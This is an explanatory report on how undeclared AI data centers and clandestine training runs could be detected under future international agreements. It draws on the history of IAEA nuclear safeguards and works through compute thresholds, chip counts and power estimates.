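# Detecting Undeclared Data Centers and Clandestine AI Training

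## Undeclared compute and why a declaration cannot reveal it

Undeclared compute is AI computing capacity that a state or company should have reported under an agreement but did not. It can be a whole data center, meaning a building of networked computers with the power supply and cooling to run them, or work that an operator hides inside a known data center. Clandestine AI training is the use of such capacity to develop a model in secret.

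Both offenses are hypothetical for now, because no international agreement in force limits AI training or obliges states to report it. Researchers have taken up the problem anyway, since governments may refuse to sign rules that a rival could break undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues may end up at a strategic disadvantage.

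### What a large training run needs

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, until its predictions fit the training data well. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Developers have since gone well past that, but the figure is convenient for a worked example.

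The arithmetic happens on AI chips, processors built for this kind of work. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at best. A large run gets perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The length of a run is then the total FLOP divided by the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed they reach:

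10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 2,500 chips, the same run takes just under four months. A violator who is short of chips can therefore partly compensate by training for longer. This is one reason Baker and colleagues define large-scale use by both number and time, as thousands of AI chips used for several months.

Builders usually put the chips that train a large model close together and join them with a specialized high-speed network. The model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread its parameters over many chips, which have to pass partial results to one another at every step. Other groups of chips work on different portions of the data at the same time, and the groups pool their corrections before the next step begins. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. If ten thousand chips were each in a different place and joined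 by slow links, most would sit idle for most of the run.

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 such servers and can draw almost 13 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is roughly the average consumption of ten thousand American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site must remove continuously. The site also needs people, from the researchers who design the training run to the technicians who replace failed parts. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on this workforce through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

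Few violators could supply all of this themselves. A cluster of this size usually involves a chip maker, a utility or turbine vendor, and a building contractor, and each holds evidence that the owner does not fully control.

### What states would declare

Wasil and colleagues expect an agreement to target unauthorized training, such as a run above an agreed number of FLOP or without a license, and unauthorized data centers, such as those that exceed a cap on computing capacity or internal network speed. To make these rules checkable, a state would have to list its large data centers with their locations, the number and type of chips in each, and the training runs that took place there. Some rules would also restrict the data or algorithms that developers may use.

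Governments and companies guard much of this information closely. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that lets an inspector confirm a fact about a model without seeing the model. They exempt smaller users of AI chips. This spares university laboratories and ordinary businesses from inspection, but it also leaves computing below the reporting threshold undeclared, and where to set that threshold is a separate problem.

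### Correct and still incomplete

Nuclear inspectors distinguish a declaration's correctness from its completeness, and the distinction applies to AI with little change. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement requires.

Suppose that a state declares six data centers holding 60,000 AI chips. Inspectors visit all six and count 60,000 chips. The serial numbers match, the electricity meters agree with the activity logs, and a sample of the training runs matches the operators' claims. Every line of the declaration is correct. But a seventh cluster of 12,000 chips is running in a former textile mill with its own gas turbines, and at the rate worked out above it could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about 24 days. Doubling the visits to the six declared sites or installing better instruments there would not reveal the mill.

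A declaration lists the sites a state has chosen to report. Inspectors can visit those sites to check that the entries are correct, but no entry leads them to a site the state left out. Evidence of an omission therefore has to come from outside the state's own account, such as from chip makers' sales records, customs data, the power grid, satellite images, or someone who worked at the undeclared site.

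A declaration still helps in that search because it records what the state admits to having. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a sudden surge in imports of high-performance chips that far exceeds the known needs of a region's declared facilities. Without the declaration, the surge would be hard to interpret. The declaration also makes a breach easier to prove once an undeclared site is found. If a state has signed a list as complete, a large AI data center missing from it is a breach whatever the owner used it for, so inspectors need not prove that a forbidden run took place there.

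Baker and colleagues make the same division in their framework. Their first goal, which concerns correctness, is to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules. Their second, which concerns completeness, is to verify that no undeclared uses exist. For this, inspectors must account for all the computing done in known AI data centers and establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The split matters because completeness can fail even at a declared site. If the fourth of the six declared sites devotes a third of its chips to an unreported run, its declared address and chip count will still be correct and will not expose the run.

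### Routes of concealment

The public literature describes four main ways to keep compute out of a declaration:

- An operator runs forbidden training in a declared data center and logs it as permitted work, such as answering customers' queries with a finished model.
- Engineers split one run over many sites, each small enough to escape notice or the duty to report, and connect them over long-distance links.
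- A state or company rents or owns chips in another country, where a subsidiary or shell company can stand in as the customer.
- A builder puts up a covert facility, underground or disguised as some other plant that uses a lot of electricity.

A violator may use both declared and covert sites, for example by doing the preparatory work at a declared site and the main run at a covert one. For each method of searching from outside, Wasil and colleagues also describe a way to evade it. An operator could hide from satellites that look for heat by pumping the heat into a large body of water. A state could avoid leaving customs records by making its own chips or using older ones. Evading one method might make a violator easier to detect by another that they describe. Older chips need more electricity for the same amount of training, so using them to avoid customs records can create a larger load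 for grid monitors to detect.

### Who would hide compute

A state's main motive for hiding compute is that, if everyone else stops at the limit, whoever exceeds it gains more than they would in an open race. The same incentive makes agreements hard to reach. A government might also hide a cluster for ordinary military secrecy or to protect it from sabotage, without planning to exceed a training limit. From the outside, a cluster hidden for these reasons looks the same as one hidden to break the limit.

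A company has a weaker form of the same incentive, because getting a license takes time and required safety tests can delay a release while competitors ship. Baker and colleagues observe that even well-meaning developers face competitive pressure to give less weight to national security risks, and they cite AI companies that have fallen short of their own safety commitments.

The two violators differ most in what they control. A government that conceals a cluster may also control the customs service, the utility and the police, so it can alter records and silence staff. Baker and colleagues examine how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. A company hiding from its own government has none of these powers, and that government can demand its electricity bills. But if the company goes undetected, the state may unknowingly make a false declaration. An omission is therefore weak evidence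 of bad faith until somebody establishes who knew about it.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government has yet had to file such a declaration under an international agreement, and none is close to having to. The United States and China have so far discussed only warnings and accidents.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Washington in September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents and promised another exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, instead of "AI". *Before the first AI crisis*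 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

The channel is meant to keep an incident or misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. In mid-November it was not yet operational, and senior officials were still relying on direct contact, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA (2026). Even a working channel would reveal little about whether a declaration is complete, because it would carry messages about accidents, not an inventory of data centers. A government with a secret cluster would also have good reason not to report an accident there.

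Expectations for the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

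The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and sets no limit on training.

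Trump's position is unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

### Why completeness matters without a treaty

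Governments already act on beliefs about how much compute their rivals have and where it is. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities rent. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing which overseas clusters serve Chinese customers, which is a form of the undeclared compute problem. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may sell there under license, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own. He may well be right, but orders would also be low if China were getting better chips by another route, and no one can tell from the orders alone which explanation is correct.

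Undeclared data centers can weaken deterrence. Suppose one state threatens to cripple a rival's data centers, by cyberattack or more destructive means, to discourage it from racing for a decisive lead in AI. The threat works only on the data centers the first state can reach. If the rival believes that a large enough cluster is hidden, it can expect to finish its training run even after losing the visible sites.

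Ignorance can also lead governments to overestimate a rival. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. It was not, and satellite photographs helped dispel the fear in 1961. Baker and colleagues see something similar beginning in AI regulation, where lawmakers in the United States and China appear to have backed away from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind each other. Good evidence that a rival has no large hidden cluster would ease that worry somewhat, even without a signed agreement.

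The same reasoning gives states a motive not to cooperate. An accurate list of a country's largest AI data centers is also a list of targets, and a government that fears a strike may withhold a site even if it intends to obey every limit on training. Any regime that asks for locations has to offer such a government some reason to disclose them.

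## How nuclear inspectors came to search for undeclared sites

States have agreed before to disclose sites that an enemy would want to strike. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, notes that nearly every state has told international inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Learning to search for sites that states had not declared took nuclear inspectors much longer than getting these declarations, and they began in earnest only after a failure in Iraq.

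### Auditing what states declared

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organization linked to the United Nations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except five recognized nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and accepts the agency's checks, known as safeguards. Each of these states signs its own safeguards agreement, based on a model that the IAEA published in 1972 as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153).

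INFCIRC/153 sets up something like an audit. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Each plant consists of one or more accounting areas, and for each area the agency calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors weigh and sample the material to check the figures, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it between visits. In a store of sealed items, such as fuel rods, the difference between the figures and the measurements should be zero. In a plant that works with powders and solutions it almost never is, because every measurement carries some error. The agency compares the difference with a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A plant that separates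 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent has a margin of error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Even when a state's nuclear accounts balance, they cover only the material recorded in them. The agency had the right and the obligation to see that safeguards reached all the nuclear material in a country, but in practice it had to request the minimum of information, avoid undue interference with industry, and confine routine inspections to agreed points inside declared plants. It therefore knew little about nuclear work anywhere else, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. INFCIRC/153 allowed "special inspections" at other places if a state's information was inadequate, but before 1991 the agency had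 not used them to look for a hidden site.

### Iraq

Iraq had signed an agreement of this kind. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in neighboring buildings. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, from less than 1 percent in natural uranium to the about 90 percent that weapons designers want. One of Iraq's methods used large electromagnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest. The United States had used the same technique during the Second World War and then dropped it as wasteful, so few Western analysts expected anyone to revive it.

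After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programs and gave inspectors far wider access than INFCIRC/153 allows. Even with that access, the inspectors needed help from an Iraqi engineer who defected to American forces and described the electromagnetic enrichment work. In June, guards kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah, and the inspectors photographed trucks driving off with the equipment. Iraq admitted to the program soon afterwards.

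Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the IAEA could have done its job better in Iraq, but they mainly blame the safeguards system. This matters for AI because more careful inspectors with the same access rights would still have had no reason to enter the building next door.

### The first repairs, and North Korea

The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, made its first changes in early 1992. It affirmed that safeguards cover material a state should have declared as well as material it did declare, and it confirmed the agency's right to hold special inspections at undeclared places. It also required states to report new plants earlier. Under the old rule, a government could wait until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when the plant might be nearly complete. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires design information as soon as the government decides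 to build, so an unreported construction site became a breach in itself, even if no uranium had reached it. Rosenthal and colleagues rank this change as the most important improvement the agency made under its existing powers.

The new approach was soon tested in North Korea. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear center. Inspectors took samples there, and laboratories worked out the plutonium's age. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes. The americium then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount present shows when the last separation took place. The samples had several different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea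 presented as its by-product. The IAEA concluded that more plutonium existed than North Korea had admitted, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

Two places near the plant seemed likely to contain the missing waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both, and the Board looked at American satellite photographs that appeared to show efforts to disguise them. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board reported the country to the Security Council, but the agency did not get its inspection.

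This is the clearest case of inspectors discovering an omission through their own measurements. They could do so because they were already inside a declared plant whose equipment retained traces of past operations. The case also showed that special inspections are weak, because demanding one is close to a public accusation and a state with something to hide can refuse.

### From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

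In late 1993 the IAEA began a wider reform called Programme 93+2, named for the two years its staff had, from 1993, to produce proposals in time for the 1995 NPT conference. Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994), writing for the US Department of Energy, described the new aim as giving assurance both that a state has not diverted its declared material and that it has no undeclared nuclear activities. The staff divided their proposals into measures the agency could take at once and measures that needed new legal authority. A committee of member states negotiated the second group between July 1996 and April 1997, and in May 1997 the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol. A state that signs an additional protocol adds it to its existing safeguards agreement.

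A state with an additional protocol has to declare much more than INFCIRC/153 alone requires. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, lists the nuclear fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, the manufacture and export of specialized equipment, and the location of government-controlled fuel-cycle research, even where it involves no nuclear material. Without the protocol, a state did not have to declare a laboratory that ran centrifuges without nuclear material.

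Inspectors also gained "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the declared plants. They can use it to check for undeclared activities or, as the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* explains, to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the state has declared. They need no proof of a violation and no vote by the Board, so complementary access is politically much easier to use than a special inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a place the state has not declared. The minimum is two hours at certain declared facilities.

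The third addition, environmental sampling outside declared plants, works because processing uranium spreads particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across, which settle on floors, ducts and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory picks out single particles and measures how much uranium-235 each contains, because a particle with 4 percent has been through an enrichment plant.

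Uranium particles are hard to remove. In 2003, Iran delayed inspectors for months before letting them take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building in the meantime. The swipe samples still picked up enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on equipment it bought abroad, and the IAEA later found that this explained much of the highly enriched material. Inspectors can therefore detect enriched uranium from a swipe without learning who enriched it.

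The negotiators narrowed the agency's original ideas to limit the cost to industry. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The protocol requires states to report only exports, with no systematic verification. Its lists also leave out all dual-use items, meaning equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

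### Judging the state as a whole

As the IAEA received more information, it could assess a country as a whole instead of auditing each plant separately. In a state-level evaluation, analysts look for inconsistencies across everything the agency knows about a country, including its declarations, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research.

Inspectors use acquisition-path analysis to decide where to look. Analysts first list the ways a country could obtain enough material for a bomb, for example by diverting fuel from a declared reactor, enriching declared uranium in a secret plant, or doing everything in secret from the mine onwards. They then estimate whether the country has the skills and equipment for each step and how quickly it could finish. The agency focuses its inspections on the steps where it could detect the fastest or most plausible paths. It therefore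 inspects a country with a large enrichment industry differently from one with a single research reactor, even if their agreements are identical.

Some governments, most prominently Russia's, objected in the early 2010s that this gave the agency too much discretion and allowed the use of politically motivated intelligence. Supporters replied that spending the same effort on comparable plants had left Iraq's secret nuclear work undetected. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, concluded that the agency had not yet completed the change.

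The method also depends on analysts thinking of the right paths. In 1990, they could easily have left Iraq's electromagnets off the list, assuming that no competent program would choose that technique. An AI verifier who considers only clusters of the newest chips could make the same mistake.

The agency draws the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, only for states with a protocol in force. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 90 such NPT members in March 2009. By June 2025, the IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force, of which 138 also had comprehensive agreements on the INFCIRC/153 model. For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The total for 2024 was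 also 75.

The work behind these findings included nearly 3,000 field verifications, almost 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to a video the agency showed at a symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Who found the later sites

The best-known undeclared sites of the following years came to light mostly through other people.

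In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, at a press conference in Washington. American intelligence agencies apparently knew of the site already, and how the exiles learned of it remains disputed. IAEA officials first visited in February 2003.

Intelligence and a confession exposed Libya's undeclared enrichment program. American and British agencies had penetrated the network through which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying parts to Libya intercepted. Muammar Gaddafi's government, which was already negotiating secretly with London and Washington, renounced its weapons programs that December. The IAEA learned of the enrichment work only then, although Libya had been under an INFCIRC/153 agreement for more than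 two decades.

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence on the site in April 2008, and inspectors visited in June. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had no Additional Protocol and refused further visits to the site, and the agency never demanded a special inspection.

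Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence had watched it for some time before Iran informed the IAEA in September 2009, days before the three countries' leaders made it public. Iran claimed it had met its obligations because it had stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2007 and owed the agency only the 180 days' notice required by the earlier version. The agency replied that a state could not drop the modified rule on its own.

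Inspectors were not the first to find the site in any of these cases. They were good at testing other people's claims, using visits or samples that did not depend on trusting the informant. Baker describes a similar division of labor, in which national intelligence agencies, which have spies and their own satellites, volunteer tips, and the IAEA follows them up alongside its own more limited information.

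Baker also reports that the strongest version of the system, a comprehensive agreement together with an Additional Protocol, has no known major failure, whereas the older agreements on their own repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That record is encouraging, but it rests on very few known attempts to cheat. It may also partly reflect which governments signed up, since states choose whether to accept a protocol. Syria never had one, and Iran never ratified its protocol and followed it only for limited periods. Violations could also have gone undetected.

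### Iran in 2026

Inspectors now face a different problem in Iran, where they know of sites they cannot enter. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The report linked these to a structured program that lasted until the early 2000s. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in soon after.

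Iran has since admitted inspectors to its Bushehr power plant but not to its enrichment sites. Before the strikes it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can say how much survives or where all of it is. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards ["legally untenable and materially impracticable"](IAEA (2026)).

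On September 9, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against the resolution. In its November 13 report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency lacked the evidence to reach that conclusion, but this does not show that Iran diverted any material.

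Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, but the bombing prevented inspectors from visiting the next day as planned. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. In a joint statement in June 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was still refusing to apply modified Code 3.1 and its Additional Protocol (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). If Iran had applied the code, the agency would have received the plant's design when the government decided to build it.

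### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker argues that states can manage the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements, as they managed similar ones in nuclear arms control, if they prepare by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and by building a modest system they can expand later. His optimism is mainly about checks on the chips themselves. Searching for hidden data centers differs from searching for hidden nuclear sites in several ways, some of which make the AI inspector's job easier.

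The most damaging difference from nuclear inspection is that AI training leaves no residue, so inspectors cannot swipe a data center's floor to learn what its chips computed. Once a training run ends, the operator can erase the logs and put the chips to permitted work or ship them elsewhere. The finished model fits on a few storage drives. Nuclear inspectors could question Iran in 2025 about work that had ended some twenty years earlier, but an AI inspector who arrives a month late may find an empty hall or an ordinary cloud business.

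The IAEA reviews a state's record once a year, which suits nuclear programs that take years, but a large AI training run can finish within a month. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing a cluster during construction than during training, so a rule like modified Code 3.1, requiring a large data center to be reported as soon as the decision to build it is made, may be more useful for AI than it has been for uranium.

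While it runs, however, a training cluster is harder to hide than a small enrichment plant. Modern centrifuges can make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year on roughly 100 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the power that a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws.

AI inspectors also have an easier supply chain to monitor. Uranium occurs in rock all over the world, more than a dozen countries mine it, and accounting under INFCIRC/153 begins only after mining and ore processing. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan. They are also separate objects with serial numbers, so auditors can count them without the measurement error found at plutonium plants. The supply chain will become harder to monitor as more countries make their own chips.

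Ordinary commercial use, however, makes undeclared AI sites harder to identify than undeclared nuclear ones. A secret hall of centrifuges has almost no innocent explanation, while a hall of AI chips has many, because banks, hospitals, film studios and universities all buy them. The 1997 protocol could leave dual-use items off its lists and still cover something useful to monitor, but an AI agreement could not, because the chips themselves are dual-use. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, but only if the rules cover very large computations in data centers and consumer chips offer no way around them.

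The politics of nuclear inspection may be the hardest part to transfer to AI. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and imposes full inspection on the others. The United States accepted all of the Additional Protocol's measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Any serious limit on AI training would have to bind the United States and China above all, and each would be the main source of intelligence about the other. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad. Iran had emptied the site before the IAEA took samples, but the samples still contained processed uranium, so the agency did not have to rely on the word of a hostile government. AI inspectors could confirm a similar tip about a hidden cluster only if they reached the building before the owner removed the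 chips.

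## Deciding how large a hidden cluster the search must find

Nuclear inspectors can compare missing material with a fixed threshold, the significant quantity, but AI verifiers have no equivalent. Most proposed agreements state their limits in FLOP, which nobody can observe from outside a building, so inspectors first have to convert the limit into chips, megawatts and floor space.

### From a training limit to a number of chips

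The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is:

days = threshold ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

The factor 86,400 converts days to seconds. If utilization, the share of rated speed a chip reaches, is again 40 percent, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days but need about 8 years to reach 10^27. A cluster of 1,000 could reach 10^24 in 29 days.

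To set a search target, inspectors solve the formula for the number of chips, which requires guessing how long a violator's training run would last. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the AI research institute Epoch AI, assumes 100 days when estimating what a US government crash program could train. In 100 days, about 2,900 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP. A year-long run needs only about 800, but it gives others more time to notice, and the model may be out of date when it is finished.

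Estimates of a chip's useful speed also differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 50 percent utilization and training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Each chip then does about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, and 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days instead of 29. Inspectors would do better to plan with the faster figure, because overestimating the speed means spending some effort on clusters too small to matter, while underestimating it may lead them to ignore a cluster that could finish the run.

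Scher and colleagues also use the run time to set deadlines for inspectors to find clusters of each size. Their draft treaty would put clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on its first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. By their figures, clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips need 1.2, 11.7 and 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so each deadline falls roughly when a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run.

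### Power and floor space

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. At Nvidia's maximum server rating, they would draw almost 13 megawatts, but servers rarely draw that much continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts. One kilowatt per chip is therefore a reasonable estimate of IT power, though slightly low, which favors the violator. Berg and Ho add 10 percent for cooling and other overhead.

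With that rule, a cluster that reaches 10^25 FLOP in 100 days draws about 3 megawatts. It fills about 600 square meters if floor area scales in proportion to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure. A hundred H100s fit in one 12-meter shipping container.

These figures describe the whole cluster, which may be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that splits 100,000 H100s across 20 data centers, with 5,000 in each. If such a split works, inspectors have to look for 6-megawatt sites instead of one site of more than 100 megawatts, although the total number of missing chips stays the same.

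### What the proposed limits require

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and his colleagues work. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. Its draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. It would also require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. The drafters chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total. They also calculated that 16 chips would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

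*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses 10^25 FLOP as an example of a training ceiling and mentions a capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second for a single cluster. Both figures come from other regulatory proposals, and they are poorly matched. A cluster with that capacity has about 100,000 H100s and would pass the ceiling in three days, but one a tenth as large would still pass it within a month. Inspectors who searched only for clusters above the stated capacity would therefore miss most of the ways to exceed the ceiling.

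Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a ban threshold, with registration required from 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten report the same two thresholds for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues that requires a license from 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to reach each ban threshold in 100 days, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and one kilowatt per chip.

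| Proposal | Banned above | Other duties from | H100s for a 100-day run | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none specified | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW |

A site that draws 290 megawatts is one of the larger industrial loads in most countries, but a site that draws 0.3 megawatts could be a supermarket. MIRI's proposal therefore gives inspectors a much harder task than the two proposals that set a ban at 10^27. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI accepts that a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 run on 1,000, and that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It gave these points little weight because it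 thinks a limit set too high could be catastrophic.

The higher limits come with other rules that a small cluster could break. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues' plan also bans computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) and requires a license from 10^17 (about 100 H100s). A company with 500 unlicensed H100s would breach that plan, although its cluster would need more than 150 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators have to decide whether the search should aim at every breach or only at clusters that could do serious harm. If they don't decide, inspectors may spend most of their time on cases like this one.

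Existing laws give little guidance because their compute thresholds determine when developers take on legal duties, not when training is banned. A reader commenting on MIRI's post noted that the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. The reader suspected that legislators chose both for political feasibility rather than from an analysis of danger.

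### A level of danger or a share of the world's compute

Proposals also differ on what makes a hidden cluster large enough to matter. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If a certain amount of training can produce a system that nobody can control, a cluster able to do that training is dangerous no matter how many chips the rest of the world has declared.

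The other view measures a hidden cluster against declared compute. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect" that supports this view. When a better training method becomes available to everyone, the developers with the most chips also benefit, so they tend to stay ahead. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If only hidden clusters above 1 percent of that total mattered, inspectors would look for clusters of more than about 200,000 chips. This threshold would rise as the world's stock of chips grows.

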